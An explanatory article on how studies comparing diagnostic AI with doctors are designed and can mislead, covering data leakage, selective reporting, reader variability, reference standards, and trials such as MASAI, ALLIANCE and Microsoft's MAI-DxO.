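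These figures are scores for diagnostic reasoning, not rates of diagnostic accuracy. The scoring sheet gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and sensible next steps. A doctor short of time might notice a finding without writing it down, while a language model tends to write everything down, so some of the gap may reflect how complete the written answers were. The physicians who scored 74% also had help, although summaries of the trial sometimes imply that they worked unaided.

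The 92% comes from only six cases, which the researchers ran through GPT-4 three times each. GPT-4 scored an estimated 16 points higher than the group without it, with an interval from 2 to 30. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used a language model once or never. If the researchers refined the prompt on the study cases, that would have favoured GPT-4 further. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case, so GPT-4 did not have to examine anyone or decide what to ask.

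The trial had one important strength. Nobody had ever published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

### Cases the AI has seen before

Most studies use published cases, which may be in the AI's training data. This overlap, called data leakage, usually favours the AI, although a well-read doctor may also remember a famous case.

One test for leakage is to give a model the start of a text and ask it to continue. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of published case reports. The second sentences they wrote bore little resemblance to the originals, and they could not reliably name the journals or authors. *EarlyDx* (2026) cut radiology reports in half and compared each model's continuation with the real second half. Because radiologists use many stock phrases,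 it also compared the continuation with a randomly chosen report. Two proprietary models matched a few ten-word fragments of the real text and none of the random reports, and the longest match was short enough to be a stock phrase. Even if a model matched none of the real text, that would not rule out leakage, because a model can learn that a certain set of symptoms goes with a certain answer without being able to recite the report.

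A second method compares a model's performance on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They found no consistent advantage on cases published before each model's cutoff.

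This is reassuring, but not very strong evidence. If about half of the cases fell on each side of a model's cutoff, the margin of error on the difference would be close to 20 percentage points, so a leak that added ten points could easily go unnoticed in any one model. Lopez and colleagues call the analysis a partial check, and they mainly studied how doctors' suggestions influence the models.

The later cases may also happen to be harder or easier. Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps to separate the effect of difficulty from leakage. Suppose an older and a newer model both score 80% on cases from before both cutoffs and 65% on cases from after both. On the cases in between, which only the newer model could have been trained on, the newer model scores 80% and the older one 65%. Leakage would explain that pattern, but harder cases alone would not.

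Testing a model on recent cases keeps it from relying on memory only if the cases are dated by when news of their outcomes could first have appeared. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested whether language models could forecast which cancer drug trials would run to completion. When the researchers grouped the trials by the date on which results were posted, the models did not seem to be relying on memory. But every trial had reached its primary completion date before the training cutoff of one of the models, Claude, and the models could name most of the trials from their registry numbers, even in the newest group. News of how a trial went can reach the internet well before the official results.

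### The best of many attempts

Reporting only the best of many prompts or settings can inflate an AI's score. Suppose ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a team tests each on the same 100 cases. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the configurations' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 77% on average, seven points above its true accuracy. The inflation is smaller if the configurations tend to fail on the same cases.

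Some configurations really are more accurate than others. Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-5 ranked the right diagnosis first in 43.9% of cases when its reasoning was set to minimal and 58.0% when it was set to low. A team that tested only the minimal setting would have seriously understated the model's accuracy. The fair procedure is to choose the configuration on a separate set of cases, then run it once on the test cases.

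### Readers and cases are both samples

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about radiologists in general, not just those who took part in the study. The participants are therefore a sample of radiologists, just as the scans are a sample of all the scans they might have read. Radiologists call the people who interpret images "readers", and a study in which several readers interpret the same cases is a multi-reader, multi-case study.

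Suppose five radiologists each read 1,000 scans and get 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% right, an average of 80%. An AI gets 85% right on the same scans, a lead of five points. If the researchers pool the radiologists' 5,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 2.5 to 7.5 points, and the AI seems clearly better.

This calculation leaves out the differences between the radiologists. Their scores have a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the average of five is a rough estimate of the profession's average. Another five might easily have averaged 84% or 76%. Allowing for this, the interval runs from about −5 to 15 points, and the study no longer shows that the AI is better than the average radiologist. More scans would hardly narrow the interval, but with 20 radiologists and the same spread of scores it would be about 1 to 9 points, and the study would still show that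 the AI is better.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out what each type of analysis allows researchers to conclude:

| Treated as a sample | Treated as fixed | The result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | Neither | Similar readers and similar cases |
| Cases | Readers | Similar cases, but only these readers |
| Readers | Cases | Similar readers, but only these cases |

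It recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about both. The studies in the 2014 review had a median of six readers, and 69% had fewer than ten. Goh and colleagues' analysis allowed for variation between physicians and between cases, which helps explain why the interval for GPT-4's lead is so wide. Running a model three times measures only how much that model's answers vary, so it isn't equivalent to testing three readers, but a claim about that model requires nothing more.

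Experts can differ widely. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared an AI with seven reviewers who looked for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Measured against the majority opinion, the reviewers' sensitivities ranged from 12.5% to 100%. The AI had a higher sensitivity than most reviewers, at 87.5%, but a lower specificity than most. Only eight recordings showed a prolonged seizure by the majority opinion, so one recording could change a sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. Because each reviewer's own vote helped decide the majority, the researchers also rescored each reviewer against the majority of the others, and one reviewer's sensitivity fell from 75% to 60%.

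### The average expert, the best expert or a team

Researchers can compare an AI with the average expert or the best one, and the same human answers can lead to opposite conclusions. *Artificial intelligence for the detection and classification of occupational pneumoconioses*, a review of AI for lung diseases caused by dust, describes a study in which the AI was 95.4% accurate and three radiologists scored 86.2%, 93.1% and 96.6%. The AI was about three and a half points more accurate than the average radiologist but less accurate than the best one. With only three radiologists, the margin of error on the first comparison is about 13 points. The second comparison is no more certain, because the percentages match 83 correct answers out of 87 for the AI and 84 for the best radiologist, so the difference may be a single case.

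Picking the top-scoring expert after the test inflates the human score, just as picking the best prompt inflates the AI's, because part of the top score is luck. If the aim is to compare the AI with a strong expert, it is fairer to choose that expert beforehand, based on experience or results on other cases.

Combining several experts' answers also makes them harder for an AI to beat. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote on yes-or-no questions is right 89.6% of the time. An AI with 85% accuracy would be more accurate than each doctor but less accurate than the three voting together. Real doctors make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from voting is usually smaller.

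The right comparison depends on what the AI would replace. In breast screening, some programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and an AI that beats one radiologist may not beat the pair. Mammography studies differ in whether they compare the AI with one radiologist or two, and in which readers they use. According to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, one well-known study matched the AI to the average specificity of general and specialist radiologists from the US and Europe, while another set different thresholds for different groups of readers. Claims that AI "matched radiologists" can therefore refer to quite different standards.

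### How researchers document human baselines

Readers can only judge these choices if researchers describe them. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used research on measurement and AI evaluation to write recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They turned these into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. This undermines many claims of "super-human" performance, but it does not show that people would outperform AI in a better test.

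A later audit, *HumanVQA* (2026), examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of those, one stated how long people had to answer, and one gave the resolution of their screens. If a model does better than people at reading small print in a photograph, readers of the 48 reports that didn't give the resolution can't tell whether the print was legible on people's screens.

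*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

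### Should doctors be tested with the AI?

Many hospitals would use AI to help doctors, so testing AI against doctors may be the wrong experiment. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, argues that researchers should directly compare doctors with and without AI, because an accurate model does not necessarily make its users more accurate. For example, in Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 did well alone but barely helped the doctors who could use it. Supporters of this view also worry that testing AI against people encourages developers to build replacements for them instead of tools that help them.

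Later trials of assisted doctors have had mixed results. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a pooled analysis of 42 studies that found a small average gain of 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical doctor with AI would do better than about 59% of doctors without it. Most of the studies were preprints or used simulated settings. In ALLIANCE, a rheumatology trial, doctors' accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with a certified AI system. They improved no more than doctors using conventional search, but took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Medical students gained far more in another rheumatology trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, getting 77.5% of diagnoses right with AI and 32.4% without it.

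The results are better for finding abnormalities in images. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard double reading. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity, so the gain did not come from calling more healthy women back.

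Better decisions do not always lead to measurably healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers (health workers with a three-year diploma). Experts who reviewed a sample of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a large benefit is unlikely and a modest one is possible.

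Testing an AI alone does not show whether clinicians will follow its advice or whether their mistakes will make its answers worse. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the clinical officers' AI had raised its most serious type of alert. They judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 20%. When Lopez and colleagues showed models a doctor's list of possible diagnoses that left out the right one, the models became less likely to include it in their own lists, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by almost 30 for GPT-4o.

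Short trials of doctors using AI can also miss the effects of long-term use. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study's before-and-after design cannot rule out other causes. But if routine AI use did cause the drop, comparing doctors with and without AI after they have come to depend on it would overstate its benefit.

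Testing the AI alone still matters when it will work alone. One system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease gives its result without a specialist checking the image. In a trial of 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. A trial of specialists assisted by the system would not show whether it is safe to use without them. The most useful comparison is then with whoever would otherwise examine those patients. In some clinics that is a general doctor, and in others no one would examine them.

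## How much do these faults change results in practice?

Two large projects measured how much design faults change published accuracy figures. They used studies of ordinary medical tests, not AI, but their method shows which faults matter most and how certain that is.

### Flawed and sound studies of the same test

Both projects started from meta-analyses that each gathered many studies of one test for one condition. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers compared the diagnostic odds ratios of studies with and without a particular flaw, then averaged the result over all the tests. If flawed studies of a blood test have a typical diagnostic odds ratio of 60 and sound studies have one of 40, the relative diagnostic odds ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. A value above 1 means that studies with the flaw report higher accuracy.

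Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 218 evaluations of tests from 184 studies. Fifteen of the evaluations met all eight quality criteria. For each fault, the researchers compared the diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of accuracy, in studies with the fault and studies without it. It was 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that recruited ill people and a separate control group, the largest difference they found. It was 2.2 times as high (1.5 to 3.3) when positive and negative results got different reference standards, and 1.3 times as high (1.0 to 1.9) when the people applying the reference standard knew the test's result. Poor reporting also went with higher accuracy. The diagnostic odds ratio was 1.7 times as high (1.1 to 2.5) in papers that gave no criteria for the test and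 1.4 times as high (1.1 to 1.7) in those that didn't describe the patients.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise with 31 other meta-analyses, covering 487 studies. Only one study had all 13 of the design features they wanted. Their model estimated the effect of each flaw while adjusting for the others:

| Design feature | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
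|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
| Other case-control designs | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) |
| Random sample instead of consecutive patients | 1.7 (0.9–3.2) |
| Non-consecutive patients | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Retrospective data collection | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Different reference standards for different patients | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Index test formed part of the reference standard | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
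| Threshold chosen after the results | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) |
| Incomplete or no blinding | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Some patients never got the reference standard | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |
| Unsuitable time gap between the two tests | 1.1 (0.7–1.6) |
| Harder mix of patients ("increased challenge") | 1.0 (0.6–1.7) |
| Easier mix of patients ("limited challenge") | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) |
| Reference standard that combined several tests | 0.9 (0.5–1.8) |
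| Treatment between the two tests | 0.9 (0.6–1.4) |
| Patients selected by other test results | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) |
| Patients selected because a doctor had referred them for the index test | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |

These ratios are easier to judge as changes in sensitivity. If specificity stays the same, the ratio multiplies the odds that the test detects an ill person. A test with a sensitivity of 80% detects four ill people for each one it misses. A ratio of 1.5 raises that to six for each one missed, a sensitivity of 85.7%. A ratio of 3.0 gives 92.3%, and a ratio of 0.5 gives 66.7%. The change also depends on the starting sensitivity. A ratio of 1.5 raises a sensitivity of 50% to 60%, but raises one of 95% only to 96.6%.

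A gain of six points is as large as many of the leads that AI studies report, but the ratios describe one test at a time. Suppose an AI has a true sensitivity of 80% and doctors have 70%, with the same specificity, and a flaw triples both sides' odds of detecting the disease. Their apparent sensitivities are then 92.3% and 87.5%, so the flaw cuts the AI's lead from 10 points to about 5. The flaw distorts the comparison more when it affects only one side. Comparing the AI's 92.3% with the 85% that better doctors achieved in an ordinary clinic makes the AI seem seven points ahead when it is really five points behind.

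### Where the two projects disagree

Lijmer and colleagues found no average effect of non-consecutive enrolment, whereas Rutjes and colleagues found a ratio of 1.5. The later team suggests that a test looks better when researchers leave out complicated patients, and worse when they leave out obvious cases because the reference standard is expensive or invasive. The balance of these opposing effects may have differed between the two collections of studies.

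Both projects linked extreme patient groups and mixed reference standards to higher accuracy, but the later project's estimates are much less certain. It included only five studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, from two meta-analyses. The overestimate was severe for a test for gram-negative infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The later model also allowed a flaw's effect to vary from test to test, which gives wider intervals but seems more realistic than the earlier model's assumption of a common effect. For mixed reference standards, the variation that Rutjes and colleagues estimated implies a ratio between about 1.0 and 2.5 for two thirds of tests, so the average of 1.6 is a poor guide to any single study.

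Neither project shows that the flaws caused the higher accuracy. Nobody assigned designs to research teams at random, and teams that chose a convenient design may also have had newer equipment, more skilled operators or a stronger wish to see the test succeed. Adjustment can remove only the differences that papers report, and 167 of the 487 studies didn't say how they had sampled their patients. Chance is another possible explanation. The later model produced 23 ratios, counting the categories for missing information. About one would reach statistical significance by chance, and only three did.

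A ratio close to 1 doesn't show that a flaw is harmless either. In the earlier biopsy example, correcting for verification bias lowered sensitivity from 90% to 47% and raised specificity from 80% to 98%, but the diagnostic odds ratio was 36 both before and after. Measuring only odds ratios would therefore show no effect from a flaw that hid more than half of the missed disease.

### What reviewers found in studies of AI

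Reviewers of AI research have mostly rated the faults without measuring their effects. In 2019 Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues pooled 14 studies that had tested deep-learning systems and health professionals on the same images, and found sensitivities of 87.0% for the systems and 86.4% for the professionals. In 2020 Myura Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of 81 comparisons between deep learning and clinicians as having a high risk of bias. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) collected the ratings that reviewers had given to 423 studies of diagnostic AI. Patient selection was the most common problem, with a high or unclear risk of bias in 57.5% of studies, compared with 28.6% for the reference standard.

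For language models and other generative AI, Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, reviewed 83 studies published up to June 2024 and rated 76% of them at high risk of bias. Only 17 studies included physicians. The models averaged 52.1% accuracy, and the pooled differences all leaned towards the physicians:

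| Comparison group | Physicians' lead over AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 points | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 points | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 points | 4.4 to 27.1 |

Most of these studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the experts' lead is weak evidence about how current models would compare. The middle row is also weaker evidence that AI equals non-expert doctors than the usual summary suggests, because the interval includes a lead of about 15 points for either side.

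Takita and colleagues found no significant difference in results between studies at high and low risk of bias (p = 0.92). This offers limited reassurance, because they rated studies at high risk mainly for small test sets and undisclosed training data, and small test sets make estimates less precise without biasing them. They also rated most studies at low risk for the choice of participants, so their comparison was unlikely to show how much that choice affects results. They found signs of publication bias as well.

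Reviews from 2026 cover narrower questions, and some favour the AI. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pooled eight studies in which AI and clinicians had assessed the same patients. The AI had a sensitivity and a specificity of 88%, compared with 77% and 80% for clinicians. It did better on both measures, so a lower threshold can't explain its lead, though averaging the clinicians' results may explain part of it. The studies lacked formal tests of the paired results, and the task was to tell two diseases apart, which is easier than finding either one among everyone with stomach pain.

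*Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* includes 31 studies of torn knee ligaments, but only 4 compared AI and radiologists on the same scans. AI had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91%, compared with 85% and 90% for radiologists. The confidence intervals for sensitivity don't overlap, but they are probably too narrow because the results varied so much between studies.

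Even a review of prospective studies can contain an indirect comparison. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found nearly equal figures for dermatologists and AI in their melanoma review, but they pooled results from nine groups of dermatologists and five AI groups, and only three studies compared the two directly. Some of the pooled AI results therefore come from different patients than the dermatologists' results.

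### The same mammograms, two reference standards

Changing one part of a study while keeping the patients and the AI the same gives much better evidence about cause. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) did this with Google's mammography AI and the scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when the team counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers found over 39 months, including those found at the next routine screen. Specificity was about 94% both times.

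The first reference standard favours the human readers because it counts a cancer only if their joint decision sent the woman for further tests, so that decision could not miss one. By the longer standard, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7%, ten points below the AI, and a specificity of 95.2%. The AI flagged about 208 more women with cancer than the first reader did and raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms, about five for each extra cancer. The better reference standard made the AI's accuracy look far worse, but it also revealed an advantage over the first reader that a study limited to screen-detected cancers could easily have missed.

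The AI's true advantage may be smaller, because a flag counted as a detection if the woman later had cancer, even if the AI had marked the wrong place. Among the flagged cancers that appeared between screenings, the AI had marked the correct breast in 88% and the exact lesion in 58%. Further tests at the time might have found nothing in some of these women. The rule also helped the human readers, though, because the study had no digital record of where they had seen something suspicious.

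The team then ran the AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using scans from about 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The area under the curve was still 0.98, so the AI ranked the scans as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the new scans. After an adjustment, the AI flagged 6.7% and 10.0%. This phase included only 73 cancers, too few to establish whether the AI or the readers were better in current use, but it showed that a sound retrospective result doesn't guarantee a usable threshold.

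### MASAI and the cancers that screening misses

The Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported mammogram reading went further by letting AI affect patients' care. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising radiologists' work, and does not show how the AI would perform alone.

Sánchez describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The full trial found 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper. That paper also cites two studies without random assignment, in which AI raised detection by 17% and 18%. The systems and screening programmes differed, but the randomised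 trial gives no sign that weak design produced the benefit in those two studies.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded, since the upper limit was just under 1.20. They did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, although a reduction is more likely than an increase.

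The gain in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant. But a screening programme's sensitivity is the number of cancers it detects divided by the sum of detected and interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. So roughly two thirds of the gain came from detecting more cancers, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

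Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case detecting them leads to needless treatment. The position paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules, which supports the same view. However, slow-growing invasive tumours also tend to be small and confined to the breast. Comparing the AI and non-AI groups at later screenings would help, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if its extra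 cancers were merely found early.

### Faster diagnoses that were no more accurate

The randomised ALLIANCE trial gave a less favourable result for Prof. Valmed, language-model diagnostic software that received European certification in March 2025. The software saved doctors time but made them no more accurate than conventional search did. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the software alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, the same share as the doctors who used it, so they had little accuracy to gain from it. The right diagnosis was among three suggestions in 49.2% of cases for doctors using the software and 39.2% for those using conventional search, but this difference was not significant.

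The trial's design dealt with several faults common in AI studies. The comparison group could look things up, and the reviewers who judged the answers did not know which group had given them, according to the trial's registration on Veeva, *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*. But each doctor saw the same three cases, all from published reports of rare diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. About 120 answers per group are too few to rule out a gain or loss of ten points, and three different cases might have produced quite different scores.

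The time saving may not apply to other users or software either. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial, found a large gain in accuracy, but the students with AI took 505 seconds per case and the others took 287. Doctors in ALLIANCE may have saved time partly by accepting the software's answer too readily. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% when they used it, although only a third of their first choices were right, and the researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance.

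Combining such trials does not yet settle whether AI makes doctors more accurate. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only two peer-reviewed studies to pool for accuracy. It estimated that help from a language model multiplies accuracy by 1.59, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the true effect could be a large decrease or a large increase.

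### From better diagnoses to healthier patients

An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the new treatment works better. Suppose AI raises the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 90%. If half of the newly correct diagnoses change the treatment, and one in ten of those changes prevents a treatment failure, AI would prevent five failures per 1,000 patients. If 2% of patients would otherwise have had a failure, a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this reduction, and more if it randomized clinicians instead of patients.

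The Kenyan trial of AI support for clinical officers had this problem. After adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. With 9,347 patients analysed, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and detecting a modest effect on them would take more than 100,000 patients.

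Better record-keeping may also explain some of the AI group's higher ratings for diagnosis and treatment in the trial. Experts judged both from the clinical notes, which were more complete in that group. The groups did not clearly differ on specific measures of care, such as whether patients got the right antibiotics or doctors identified high blood pressure. Clinical officers with AI were slightly less likely to identify people at risk of diabetes, but this could be chance because the trial measured so many outcomes.

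## How do two headline claims of 2026 hold up?

In April 2026 *Science* published a study in which an OpenAI language model outperformed physicians on most of a series of diagnostic tasks, one of them based on real emergency patients. In October the journal published Microsoft's results for MAI-DxO, the tool that Reuters described as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Both teams took more care than most and found large leads for AI. How much those leads mean depends on the participants, the index test, the target condition and the analysis, the four things that QUADAS-3 examines.

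### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

MAI-DxO is a way of running existing language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes how a single model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses tests to distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the top-ranked one, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the work for consistency. After each round, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

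One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The team built its benchmark from 304 consecutive diagnostic cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and the doctor or AI must ask for everything else. This is an advance on studies that give them a finished summary. The team also hid the 56 newest cases from its developers until the system was final. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones, so memorised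 answers probably don't explain the result.

The researchers used consecutive cases, so they could not pick favourable ones, but the journal had already chosen its cases for difficulty and teaching value. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives because none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint.

### An information source that knew the answer

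A language model called the Gatekeeper played the patient and the laboratory. It had the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, but was instructed to release only what a doctor could have learned from the question asked or the test ordered. It refused vague requests and gave no interpretations.

Doctors and AI systems often asked for tests that the published case did not mention. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this revealed which lines of inquiry the original doctors hadn't followed. So the team had it invent plausible results that fitted the rest of the case, without marking them as invented.

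A case in the preprint's appendix shows how much the diagnosis can depend on these invented results. A 63-year-old woman had breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. MAI-DxO first ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, as the most likely diagnosis and ordered a blood test for the IgG4 antibody. The Gatekeeper invented a normal result. MAI-DxO then moved Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare blood disorder, to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy, noting which cells would prove the diagnosis. The Gatekeeper invented a biopsy result with those cells and leg X-rays with the typical bone changes.

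In a well-designed diagnostic study, the people who carry out the index test don't know the reference diagnosis, but here the Gatekeeper, which supplied the test results, had access to it. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or come back unclear, while an invented result that has to fit the known diagnosis will tend to be clear. This probably made both the doctors and the AI look more accurate than they were, with a larger benefit to whichever side more often ordered the decisive test. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses flagged only eight as potentially problematic and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. Their review is good evidence against crude hints, but it didn't check whether invented results were clearer than real ones.

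The automated grading is less of a worry. Another language model, o3, compared each final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 56 of MAI-DxO's answers and 56 of the doctors'. Their agreement with o3, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for the AI's answers and 0.87 for the doctors'. They disagreed with o3 on only five of the 112 answers, and in four of those they thought the grade was too strict. Even if all five had been the AI's answers, correcting them would have changed its score on those cases by at most nine points, much less than its lead of about 60.

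### Why the doctors scored 20%

In the preprint, MAI-DxO running on o3 diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for 21 doctors from the US and the UK. The doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, whereas the AI's score covers all 304. This difference slightly understated the AI's lead, since the version of MAI-DxO without a spending limit scored 81.9% on the full set and 83.9% on the 56.

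The conditions for the doctors had a much larger effect. The team barred them from using search engines, textbooks and language models because the published cases and their answers are online. This was sensible, but it also took away tools they use at work. The team asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and they averaged 36 each at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total. Most of these patients would also have gone to specialists. Nori and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of cases, and ask whether an AI should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital team.

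Most of the lead came from the underlying model. o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with the panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. A more elaborate version that combined several panels reached 85.5%, a significant improvement. Even GPT-4o, an older model, scored 49.3% alone, while the best doctor scored 41%. For a strong model, the panel's main benefit was lower cost. On the price list the team used, each case cost $7,850 with o3 alone, $2,963 with the doctors and $2,396 with the most economical high-scoring version of MAI-DxO.

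### From 4.0 times as accurate to 1.7

In the October paper, some of the doctors could consult references, and more ordinary patients were added. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports the main results, and the rounded figures Microsoft announced match them.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio of scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint: journal cases, doctors without references | 79.9% | 19.9% | 4.0 | 60.0 points |
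| 2026 paper: journal cases, doctors with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47.1 points |
| 2026 paper: 325 emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 33.5 points |

MAI-DxO's score hardly changes from row to row, so the ratio falls almost entirely because the doctors do better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of references in the first drop or of ordinary patients in the second, because several things changed at once. Between the first two rows, both the rules for the doctors and the AI changed. Microsoft tested newer models, of which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Between the second and third rows, the diseases, the source of the records and the reference diagnoses all changed.

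The Korean article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison, because it relays Microsoft's announcement that doctors without references scored 22% on the journal cases. Doctors with references scored 36.1%, about 14 points higher, and the AI's advantage over them was 2.3 times rather than 3.7. The difference measures the effect of references only if the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike. The 36.1% may also overstate the doctors' ability if any of them came across the published answers, which was the reason for the original ban on references.

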